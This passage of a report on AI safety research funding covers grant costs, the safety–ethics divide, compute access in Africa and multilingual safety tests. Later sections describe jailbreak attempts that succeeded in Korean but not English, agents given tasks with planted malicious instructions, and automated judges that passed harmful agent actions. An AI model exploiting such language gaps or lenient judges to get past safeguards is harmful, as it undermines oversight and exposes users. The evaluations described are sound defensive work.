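| Other costs | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $83,000 | $300,000 |
| Balance from a $100,000 grant | $17,000 left over | $200,000 short |

With the salary included, the study with people costs about eleven times as much as one computational paper, not 300 times. Even so, nobody who needs $300,000 will apply to a funder that splits $1.2 million into twelve equal grants. Those grants can support twelve computational teams and thirty-six papers, while the same money would pay for four studies of people. If the funder judges its programme by the number of papers, the equal grants will look like the better investment, whatever anyone learned from them.

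Each of the two cost figures comes from a single interviewee's remark, and neuroscience studies are probably among the more expensive. A survey of paid online participants could be done for $100,000. Equal grants may therefore affect which people researchers study, as well as whether they study people at all. Interviewees told Bo and colleagues that crowdworkers and students are much easier to recruit than patients or medical specialists, but one worried that studies of these easier-to-recruit groups are less relevant and less valid.

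This research can also take a long time. One interviewee said that fieldwork might take ten times as long as other research and still be smaller in scale. Another had to recruit participants several times because scammers kept applying. The 26 researchers whom Majumdar and colleagues interviewed build AI systems for social causes rather than evaluate AI, but they described similar pressures. They said fieldwork takes months and leads to few papers, which are what universities reward. Longer grants would help with this, but they would do less for the doctoral student in the Bo study whose adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores.

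The cost argument is limited because cost depends on a study's method, not its field. A benchmark for racial bias is social-impact research and can be cheap, while a controlled trial of how much AI helps people with a dangerous task is safety research and can be very expensive. High costs are therefore a reason to give larger grants to studies with people in both fields, rather than to create a separate social-impact budget. Equal grants do hurt social-impact researchers more, because they rely more on such studies. In the survey, researchers on the social side of AI did them significantly more often than technical researchers.

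The wording of a funding call, like its size, can discourage studies with people. Bo and colleagues cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK's Alignment Project as programmes aimed mainly at technical work, and argue that such calls deter researchers from proposing these studies. They also warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a study look well grounded. A funder that required human participants without paying for careful design would get more human-washing. All six authors do research with people, so they have an interest in the recommendation, though one grant reviewer they interviewed had already seen funders becoming more open to such work.

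### Should safety and social impact share a budget?

The dispute over budgets comes partly from the split between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that the two groups mostly work apart. A larger study looked at whether they discuss each other's ideas.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. Half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest came from an existing collection of safety papers and from 35 safety laboratories and researchers. An AI model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both fields, and rated 95.4% of them low on both. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions, 59 did both, and 32 argued against the other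 field without combining the two fields' concerns.

The 95.4% includes papers that are disengaged without being hostile. A mathematical paper on making image classifiers robust, for example, has no particular reason to discuss discrimination, and many other papers mention the other field only in passing. Open attacks made up less than 1% of the total, although the study left out social media and online forums, where the arguments may be sharper. The sizes of the small groups are approximate because the two researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

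One argument for a shared budget is that AI safety and social-impact researchers already study some of the same problems, such as how to explain a model's decisions, how to prevent misuse and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. With separate budgets, funders can pay twice for the same idea. They can also miss cases where one field's remedy causes a harm that the other field studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. A researcher funded to reduce toxicity might report such a method as a success, while one funded to study bias might never test it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact, which a joint programme could fund more easily.

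Separate budgets might be needed because some subjects would probably get less money from a shared one. Work on labour conditions and the environment is much more common in the ethics papers than in the safety papers, which almost never use methods that involve the affected people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (the latter also works at Google DeepMind) favour more cooperation on shared problems but acknowledge that separation lets each community pursue its own questions without having to compromise.

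Large developers' publications suggest what can happen when one organisation sets priorities for both safety and social-impact research. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, a category that included ethics and bias. The companies concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities. But a charitable funder would not share the companies' commercial motives, so it might divide a joint budget differently.

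Researchers outside the companies also wrote little about the social effects of AI. Strauss and colleagues searched company and university papers for high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Both figures are probably too low, because the search relied on a few keywords and could miss, for example, a paper on medical diagnosis that never mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. Still, the similar percentages suggest that moving money from companies to universities would change less than funding research specifically on the neglected subjects.

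Much of the disagreement is about who would judge the applications. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers preferred studies with people over other methods less strongly than researchers on the social side did. A panel made up mostly of technical safety researchers might therefore rank proposals for such studies lower, even if its rules encouraged them. Most of the survey's participants were recruited at a conference where, according to one governance researcher, "the safety groups have money and presence". A mixed panel could reduce this risk without a second budget if social-impact researchers had real votes.

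Nobody appears to have tested whether shared or separate budgets produce better research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, and they list its influence on the divide as an open question. For now, the argument for separate money is strongest for labour and environmental impacts, which developers increasingly ignore and safety researchers rarely study. It is weakest for problems the communities already share, such as unreliable benchmarks.

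A separate budget would also need a clear purpose, because calling a programme "social" guarantees very little. In the "AI for good" programmes that Lin and colleagues examined, funders mostly expected communities to comment late in a project, without the power to change its subject. A strict division between safety and social-impact budgets could leave studies that belong to both fields, such as the comparison of health advice in English and Hausa, without a funder.

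## What keeps researchers in most countries out?

Researchers outside a few rich countries have trouble getting chips, paying bills in dollars, qualifying for grants, reaching conferences and finding institutions to work in. The shortage of chips gets the most attention, but some studies need very little computing and still leave local researchers out of the design and analysis. Most of the evidence comes from Africa, so it may not apply to countries such as India or Brazil.

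### Where the chips are

Researchers train and run most large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that they can buy or rent by the hour from cloud companies. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed the data-centre clusters of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023, and recorded which types of Nvidia GPU customers could rent in each. They classed countries as "Compute North" if they had chips suited to training models, "Compute South" if they had chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" if they had none.

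The six companies offered GPUs in 30 countries and territories. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 clusters with GPUs. Seventeen of the 30 places had the A100, released in 2020, or a newer chip, while thirteen had only the V100, from 2017. South Africa, the only African country on the list, was among the thirteen. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a later count that found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models. South Africa was still the only African country, and Brazil was the only South American one. The earlier list, from 2023, had also included Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the two counts probably used different methods and should not be read as a trend.

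The map is a poor guide to what a researcher can use. Norway, Belgium and Finland had no GPUs on the 2023 list, yet a researcher in Oslo could rent one in another country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues drew the map to find out which governments could regulate AI through hardware on their own territory. It records the types of chip but not how many there are, because cloud companies keep that secret. The updated version that the OECD now maintains has the same problem.

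A researcher in Nairobi can do the same, over a slightly slower connection. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the median round trip for a signal from Africa to Amazon's or Microsoft's data centres took 74 to 84 milliseconds, against 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. The delay matters for live speech, but a researcher who sent 10,000 prompts one after another would lose only about ten minutes. Power cuts are more serious. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity from a reliable grid connection, according to the survey network Afrobarometer. National laws on where data may be stored can also rule out using a foreign computer.

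### How reliable is the 5% figure?

Writers on African AI often repeat that only 5% of the continent's AI talent has adequate computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes the figure to the United Nations Development Programme. The agency published it in a guest post by two entrepreneurs, *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024). Lee founded Zindi, a network of African data scientists, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa. They based the figure on data about how 11,000 Zindi members used computing power, not on a survey.

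By their account, 1% of the members, about 110 people, had GPUs at their workplace. Another 4%, about 440 people, paid to use them in the cloud, typically with credits or venture capital. Most of this group could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that limits how much computing each person gets.

The post does not explain how Zindi measured usage or over what period. Zindi's members are also not a sample of African researchers. Manouan and colleagues describe African AI practitioners as mostly students and young innovators. Some of them may never have needed a GPU, so not using one doesn't show that they couldn't get one. The post's prices are also inconsistent. It equates $1,000 a month with two hours a day on an A100, or about $17 an hour, but later equates $5,000 a month with five hours a day, or about $33 an hour. Tsado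 and Lee were also promoting a proposal for a $15 million investment in GPU clusters in Africa.

Academics elsewhere also have limited computing. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 85% of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing. But a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, while almost no Zindi member had one at work. The groups are too different for an exact comparison, but the difference in GPU access suggests that African researchers lack shared university hardware more than they lack cloud budgets.

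The 5% figure is reasonable evidence that few members of one large network owned or paid for GPUs in or before 2024, but it is not an estimate of how many African researchers have the computing power their work requires.

### When hardware is not the obstacle

A newer survey, *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), covers institutions instead of individuals. In March and April 2026, the team collected 118 profiles from universities, laboratories and other organisations in 28 countries, and kept 67 after a quality check. Institutions rated themselves from 0 to 3 on computing power, software, connectivity, energy and other needs. The weighted average score was 1.20, or 40.1% of the maximum. Nobody verified the ratings, and the team recruited through mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn, which may have missed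 the worst-connected institutions.

GPUs were among the weakest areas, along with ordinary computing power, software and connectivity. Institutions reported import restrictions, high prices and slow procurement. Many also lacked staff who could run a GPU cluster, and Korir and colleagues argue that new hardware adds much less where software support is weak. The low connectivity scores surprised them, because Africa's research networks have received considerable investment. They suspect the problem is in the final stretch of the network, within and between institutions. Tsado, who co-wrote the 5% post, and Miller warned in an article for the World Economic Forum that new African data centres could sit empty without affordable chips, reliable power and enough demand.

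Some useful studies need little hardware. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 GPU-hours to study how much recorded speech a speech-recognition system needs in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. That would cost less than $700 even at $33 an hour. A team in Barcelona used a single consumer-grade GPU to test whether AI models could read fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. Ten clinicians and researchers at African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but none helped design the study or analyse the results. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, rather than hardware.

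Other work requires a GPU. In *What effective AI capability investment looks like*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a workshop organiser describes teaching scientists to analyse videos of their experiments with a model. Training it crashed the organiser's own laptop. The method was useless to participants without a GPU, so the organiser wrote a lightweight script for the next workshop.

### The price of testing in another language

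A researcher usually needs an internationally accepted bank card to rent a chip or use a commercial model. Manouan and colleagues cite World Bank data showing that on average 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Many more use mobile money, which lets people pay by phone without a bank account, but the large cloud platforms barely support it. The problem is probably smaller for researchers than for the general population, because they are more likely to have a card and may have a university that can pay for them.

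The example below shows what the extra tokens that some languages need could do to a researcher's budget. Prices vary between models and change often, so it uses round, illustrative numbers:

- The test has 10,000 questions. In English, each question is 200 tokens long and each answer 300.
- The same text takes three times as many tokens in the other language, and the model answers in the language of the question.
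- The developer charges $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes.
- The researcher tests five models at this price and runs the test three times on each.

In English, one run costs $85, with $10 for 2 million tokens of questions and $75 for 3 million tokens of answers. Fifteen runs cost $1,275. The same runs use three times as many tokens in the other language, so they cost $3,825. The table compares these totals with the $80,000 annual salary assumed in the previous section and an assumed local research salary of $12,000.

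| | Test in English | Test in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | $1,275 | $3,825 |
| Months of pay at $80,000 a year | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Months of pay at $12,000 a year | 1.3 | 3.8 |

The lower-paid researcher testing the local language therefore spends a share of their salary twenty times as large as the higher-paid researcher testing English does. Tokens account for a factor of three and salaries for a factor of almost seven. Fairer token prices would help, but most of the gap in this example comes from the difference in salaries.

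The total also depends heavily on the size of the test. At these prices, a 128-answer study, like the one that compared health advice in English and Hausa, would cost about $3, even if every answer used the tripled token count. The main expense is the time of fluent speakers who can judge the answers. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers would raise the cost in both languages, and if it reasoned in English, the gap between them would narrow.

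Unstable exchange rates make budgeting harder. Cloud companies mostly charge in dollars, and Manouan and colleagues point to repeated devaluations of the Nigerian naira and the Ghanaian cedi. If a currency loses a third of its dollar value between the grant application and the cloud bill, a test costs 50% more in local money.

According to *Bridging the new digital divide*, an article from the mobile phone operators' association GSMA, buying a GPU costs the equivalent of 75% of annual economic output per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's output per person is around $2,000, so the GPU in that comparison must cost about $1,500. The article also mentions Nvidia chips that sell for as much as $40,000, which is more than three years' pay at a salary of $12,000.

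### Who may apply

Some funders' rules exclude most of the world. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) required applicants to be based in the UK and to have a host organisation that could receive the money. Researchers elsewhere could join a team but could not apply themselves. Mercor's fund, which covers researchers' time, model bills and conference costs, is limited to the United States and the UK, and AI Forge excludes universities outside the United States. National limits are easiest to defend for public programmes, since taxpayers may expect their money to support research at home.

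Letting outsiders take part only as partners can keep them dependent on better-funded groups. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* describes a similar problem inside the United States. The National Science Foundation runs a programme called EPSCoR for states that have received relatively little federal research funding. Researchers there may find it easier to join a large computing project than to lead one, because leading requires equipment and administrators that their universities are still acquiring. In 2024, the leading research universities in those states spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million at those in other states.

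According to Manifund, the GTR AI Safety Fund has no geographic limits, asks for a CV and a one-to-three-page proposal, and aims to respond within 21 days. Its parent foundation's named grantees since 2023, including Apollo Research and Safe AI Germany, appear to be mostly European. But the fund is new, so those earlier grants are weak evidence of whom it will support.

Open eligibility rules do not guarantee wide use of shared computing. America's shared academic computing programme has served more than 2,000 institutions across all 50 states. But researchers at the leading research universities made up about 71% of the users of such national resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

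One reason may be the time it takes to apply. The grantmaking.ai grant round, which Manifund hosts, funded 33 of 581 applications this year (5.7%), with an average grant of about $30,000. If every application had the same chance, a researcher would need to submit about 18 to expect one grant. Large universities employ people to prepare budgets and check requirements, but at a smaller institution the researcher does this work on top of teaching, and nobody pays for the time spent on failed proposals.

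### Travel, English and contacts

Conferences can affect who gets funded as well as who gets published. Coefficient Giving mostly seeks out its own grantees, so researchers its staff have never met or read are probably less likely to be offered funding. Respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues came mainly from one conference, and nearly all worked in North America or Europe, which gives a rough idea of who attends the field's events.

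If attending a conference cost $2,000, a researcher earning $12,000 a year would need two months' pay to go. BlueDot's Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, can cover travel, and BlueDot decides on applications in five days on average. Visas are a harder problem, because a grant can pay the application fee but doesn't affect the decision.

Short deadlines can exclude people who need visas, even when a programme has no nationality rule. BlueDot's Incubator Week brings founders of new organisations to San Francisco for five days, pays their expenses and offers up to $200,000 to those it backs. Applications for the session that began on 16 November 2026 closed on 11 November. Anyone who still had to apply for a visa after being accepted would have had almost no chance of arriving in time.

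Coefficient's Project Tailwind also filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated. Applicants who are less confident in English could fail this check if they used a chatbot to correct the language of an original proposal.

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but, according to Manouan and colleagues, produces less than 5% of its research. Even some research about Africa has no authors at African institutions. For example, researchers from Georgia Tech and Google used published literature to test medical AI models on herbal remedies from ten African countries. Teams outside Africa, in Singapore and the UK, the United States, or Spain, led four of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined. The twelve are well-documented cases rather than a representative sample, and counting by institution misses African researchers who work abroad.

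### Few places to work

Researchers also need employers, supervisors and organisations that can receive grants. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. This must mean 11 of 41 states, since no other whole numbers fit within the African Union's 55 members. The figure covers countries rather than research groups, so a country could count as inactive even if individual academics there work on AI safety.

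Segun and colleagues also found no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent, and they propose creating one. Adan and colleagues count Kenya's as one, and it took part in international tests in 2025, so the two papers probably define an institute differently. The Kenyan body has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly documented computing power of its own.

Training is also scarce. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) surveyed students and professionals in five African countries, who reported little structured training. They said mentorship, internships and projects with industry would help, among other things, but the survey did not test whether any of these produces more researchers.

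### Which barriers can money remove?

A grant can immediately cover the cost of using models, renting chips and travelling. It can also solve the payment problem if the funder pays the cloud company directly in dollars. Researchers face these costs again when the grant or free credits run out.

Funders need more time to improve university networks and software support and to ease the shortage of mentors. A one-year grant can buy a GPU but is unlikely to pay for training and keeping an engineer to maintain it, and an experienced supervisor takes years to develop. A research funder can buy a laboratory a generator or batteries but cannot repair a national electricity grid.

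Larger grants don't help people whom eligibility rules exclude. Funders can change those rules, and private funders could do so without spending more, although checking applicants and sending money abroad would add some work. Funders don't control visas, but they can set deadlines that leave time to apply for one, or let people take part remotely.

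## Does it matter to the findings who does the research?

Who tests an AI model can affect the results, most clearly when the work depends on a particular language or on knowledge of local crimes, laws or customs. The evidence that diverse teams do better research in general is much weaker. Many safety problems look the same in Nairobi as in San Francisco, so the benefit of broadening who does the research depends on the subject.

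The knowledge argument for wider funding needs three claims to be true:

1. People's backgrounds and locations affect which questions they ask and which failures they notice.
2. Some of those questions and failures matter for AI safety.
3. Existing teams can't get the same knowledge merely by hiring consultants or annotators, the people who score a model's answers.

If a few annotators were enough, for example, a funder could simply add a language budget to an established laboratory's grant.

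### Do people from different backgrounds study different things?

The largest relevant study, *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), analysed the dissertations of nearly everyone who received a PhD in the United States over three decades. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles that women of colour face in universities, puts the total at more than a million. Hofstra and colleagues used software to identify the topics in each dissertation and record when a dissertation connected two topics for the first time. They then measured the uptake of each new connection in later work.

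Women and students from underrepresented racial groups made more new connections between ideas than other students did, but later researchers used their connections less. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, the odds of getting a faculty job were about 5% lower for women and 25% lower for underrepresented minorities. The gaps were wider among students whose work had more impact.

The first dissertation to link beekeeping with tax law would count as novel even if the connection had little merit. The study also can't show that background itself caused the difference. For instance, students who feel unwelcome in a crowded specialism might look for subjects at its edges, and they might stop doing so if the field treated them better.

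*The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) argues that Hofstra's measure mixes two kinds of novelty. Women do more to bring together work from separate fields, and men do more to combine concepts in new ways. This undercuts the idea that one group is simply more innovative, but it supports the claim that different groups tend to make different kinds of contribution, and the knowledge argument depends only on that claim. Everyone in the data had studied at an American university, so neither paper shows much about the effect of location.

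*The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration* (AlShebli et al., 2018) examined more than nine million papers and found that ethnic diversity within teams correlated more strongly with citations than the other kinds of diversity it measured. It also matched papers by ethnically diverse teams with otherwise similar papers, and the diverse teams' papers still had about 11% more citations.

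Matching removes only the differences that researchers have measured. A famous laboratory's reputation could explain why it attracts both students from many countries and citations. A team from several places may also know more people who will read and cite its work. Citations measure attention, not whether the researchers were right or noticed something that others missed.

That difference matters for funders who want neglected questions answered. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* found that geographic diversity was the kind of diversity most consistently linked to citations. But it also cites research in which international teams produced less novel work, perhaps because the difficulty of working together pushes them towards safer projects. A funder could therefore pay for an international collaboration and get a widely cited but conventional study.

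*A novel framework for increasing research transparency* also warns that findings linking diversity to innovation are vulnerable to false discovery. Diversity and innovation can each be defined in many ways, and a researcher who tries enough definitions will eventually find a pair that correlates. The studies of science make it plausible that people's backgrounds affect what they study, but they don't show how large the effect would be in AI safety.

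### The theorem about diverse problem-solvers

Supporters of diversity often cite a mathematical result by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) presents a model in which people take turns to improve a solution. Each person starts where the last one stopped, and the group finishes when nobody can improve the solution any further. The theorem has four main conditions:

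- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- Nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best one, someone in the population can improve it.
- One type of person has the highest average score when working alone.

If these conditions hold and the pool of candidates is large enough, then at some group size, people chosen at random outperform the same number of the pool's best individual performers. The intuition, which Page gave in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), is that a group of the best problem-solvers may not be very effective if they think alike.

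An invented example shows how this works. A problem has four possible solutions, worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 points. Type A people can get from the 60-point or 40-point solution to the 100-point one, but they get stuck at 80. Type B people can get from 80 to 100, but they get stuck at 60 and 40. If every starting point is equally likely, a person working alone averages 95 points if they are type A and 75 if they are type B. The pool contains 1,000 people, half of each type.

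| How the group is chosen | Average score, two people | Average score, ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual performers | 95 | 95 |
| At random | 92.5 | 99.97 |

The ten best performers are all type A, so they all get stuck in the same place and nine of them add nothing. A random ten almost always includes both types. With only two people, though, a random group does worse on average than the two best performers, because one random pair in four consists of two type B people. Anyone who knew the types could choose one of each and score 100 every time with two people. So even in this model, choosing people with complementary skills is better than choosing at random.

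The mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* objects to using their theorem as mathematical support for policies on university admissions and hiring. Thompson's main point is that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. One condition guarantees that somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, and a large enough pool fills the "best" group with copies of the same person. The mixed group wins because it can always make progress, while the copies all get stuck at the same point.

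One reply is that Hong and Page relied on simulations as well as the theorem, and the top performers in those simulations were similar but not identical. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes the set-up, in which possible solutions lie around a circle, each with a random value, and each simulated person checks a few positions clockwise from the group's best solution so far. Diverse teams with middling individual scores could still beat more uniform teams of top scorers.

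Assigning values to solutions at random favours diversity, because a solution's neighbours give no clue to its value. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to search more widely than groups of experts when the problem is irregular enough and many search methods are available. On smoother problems, where similar solutions have similar values, a group of the best performers can do better. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

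The type of task also seems to matter. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Much AI safety research is difficult and technical, such as working out what a model's internal calculations represent. Deciding which harms a test should include is a different kind of task, which the theorem doesn't model.

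In Hong and Page's model, "diversity" means different ways of representing and searching a problem, not different nationalities or ethnicities. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they switch between meanings of the word. A Kenyan and an American who had the same doctoral supervisor may approach a problem more similarly than two Kenyans from different professions. The theorem therefore gives little support for funding research by region. A better argument for regional funding is that people in a region know specific things, such as how to read the local language.

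### Safety in ten languages

Two tests in 2025 show what speakers of different languages can find. Government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran them jointly. The main aim was to improve testing methods, so the results by language are only indicative.

The first took place in February. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but the institutes used only part of it in some languages. Human annotators marked each answer as acceptable or not, and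 so did a third AI model acting as an automated judge.

Human raters judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, though all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. But on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

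The models' clearest weakness was in resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Korean team found 98 cases in which an attempt succeeded in Korean but failed in English, and 29 in which the reverse happened.

South Korea and Japan are rich countries with strong technology industries, so weaker safeguards are not limited to poor countries or languages with little digital text. The results support the claim that some failures visible to speakers of particular languages matter for safety. A team that tested only in English would have missed the 98 attempts that succeeded only in Korean.

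But an acceptable answer wasn't necessarily a good one. In Telugu, a language spoken mainly in southern India, annotators marked many answers as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question. One model also answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Vij and colleagues had only one native speaker to check the Telugu answers, and they based each language's results on a single run.

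### Agents and their automated judges

The July test examined agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to do things such as send an email or open a file. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but the agent came across malicious instructions while working or could easily have revealed private information by mistake.

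The stronger agent passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, and the weaker one passed 23%. Across both agents, the pass rate was about 40% in English and 35% in Kiswahili. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice between those two languages. The English advantage held for the stronger agent but not for the weaker one.

These pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. Human judgement also varied. On what appear to be the same 25 English tasks, Japan's analysis gave the weaker agent a pass rate of 28% and Australia's gave it 12%. Small gaps between languages could therefore come from the annotators rather than the agents.

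The automated judges, two AI models that scored the agents' work, had more trouble. Seah and colleagues compared their scores with those of human annotators and found the judges least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most of the risks and scenarios. The table uses the Kenyan and Korean teams' figures to show how often each judge disagreed with people about whether an agent had passed a task.

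| Judge and type of task | Kiswahili | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Larger judge, fraud | 30.1% | 8.6% |
| Larger judge, leaks | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| Smaller judge, fraud | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Smaller judge, leaks | 45.2% | 28.5% |

The judges were usually more lenient than human annotators, although in Mandarin they were stricter. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless. A team that relied on these judges would often have thought the agents safer than the annotators did, and would have made its largest errors in the languages it was least able to check.

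The agents' behaviour also contributed to the disagreement between the judges and people. In Kiswahili fraud tasks, the smaller judge disagreed with people on 22% of the stronger agent's results and 53% of the weaker agent's. The weaker agent was harder to classify because it often switched to English, or asked for more information when it should have refused.

The ranking of languages also changed between tests. In February the automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), and Kiswahili wasn't among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. Different judges and more complicated tasks probably explain part of the change. Japan's team also reported that its annotators could see the automated verdicts in February, which may have influenced them, whereas in July the organisers kept those verdicts off the main annotation sheet. The finding about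 Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili therefore applies to two judges in one test and shouldn't be treated as a permanent property of those languages.

Automated judges have done better elsewhere. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o had already classified. Agreement averaged 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but the annotators' instructions copied the definitions in GPT-4o's prompt. Annotators using their own ideas of what is unsafe in their community might have agreed with the model less. The task was also easier, since they judged written answers rather than following an agent through a series of actions.

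### Do the gaps remain in newer research?

Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are now old models, so developers might have fixed these problems. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, on 75 requests for harmful content. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave between five and eight unsafe answers per language, or 35 out of 375 in total (9.3%).

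The English safeguards may have been imperfect even though they allowed no unsafe answers out of 75, because a model with a true failure rate of 4% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Still, the gap between 0% and 9.3% is too large to be explained by chance alone. Another small model labelled the answers, though, and it may have made more mistakes in some languages than in others.

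Leading commercial models may have smaller gaps, as in the Hausa health study by Gabriel and colleagues. If that holds generally, better models will weaken the case for funding safety tests in more languages. But people who rely on cheap or offline models would still face the risk, and someone would still have to check that newer models had improved.

Some dangers depend on local politics and history as well as language. Segun and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, organised their list of AI risks under the same headings as the *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. They used local cases to show what those risks look like in Africa:

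- During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio and automated social media accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions.
- In Ethiopia, AI-generated hate speech aggravated the conflict during the Tigray war.
- Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that governments will use facial recognition against their opponents.

They also warn that public opinion could be manipulated in health emergencies. False beliefs led people to attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The outbreak came before today's AI models, but it shows why a convincing false claim about a disease could be more dangerous in one place than in another. A tester elsewhere might rate the same claim as a minor error.

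Local researchers aren't always the first to notice local harm. Segun and colleagues also cite an influence campaign around Ghana's presidential election that used ChatGPT to write articles and comments. OpenAI found it and banned the accounts. The company could see how people were using its model, which helped more in detecting the campaign than living in Ghana would have.

### Can existing teams hire the knowledge they lack?

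The simplest way to test a model in another language is to translate an English test. This is cheap and makes the results easier to compare, but translation can change a question. One prompt in the 2025 tests asked a model to help "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, an ordinary word for copying, so the request no longer sounded suspicious. A model that helped with the Malay version would not necessarily have weaker safeguards in Malay.

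Some of the Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, and any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second. They asked about people in Yokohama and pupils at Japanese schools. A Telugu speaker can correct the grammar of such a question, but it still won't resemble what somebody in Hyderabad might ask.

Canada's annotators marked the Cantonese answers according to Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as copyrighted, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so the supposedly improper request was legal there. People who speak the same language can therefore judge the same answer differently because they live under different laws.

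Adapting the names and situations in a prompt, as well as translating the words, can reveal further problems. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites 2026 research in which safety filters designed mainly for English became much less accurate once researchers had fully adapted the prompts to African languages.

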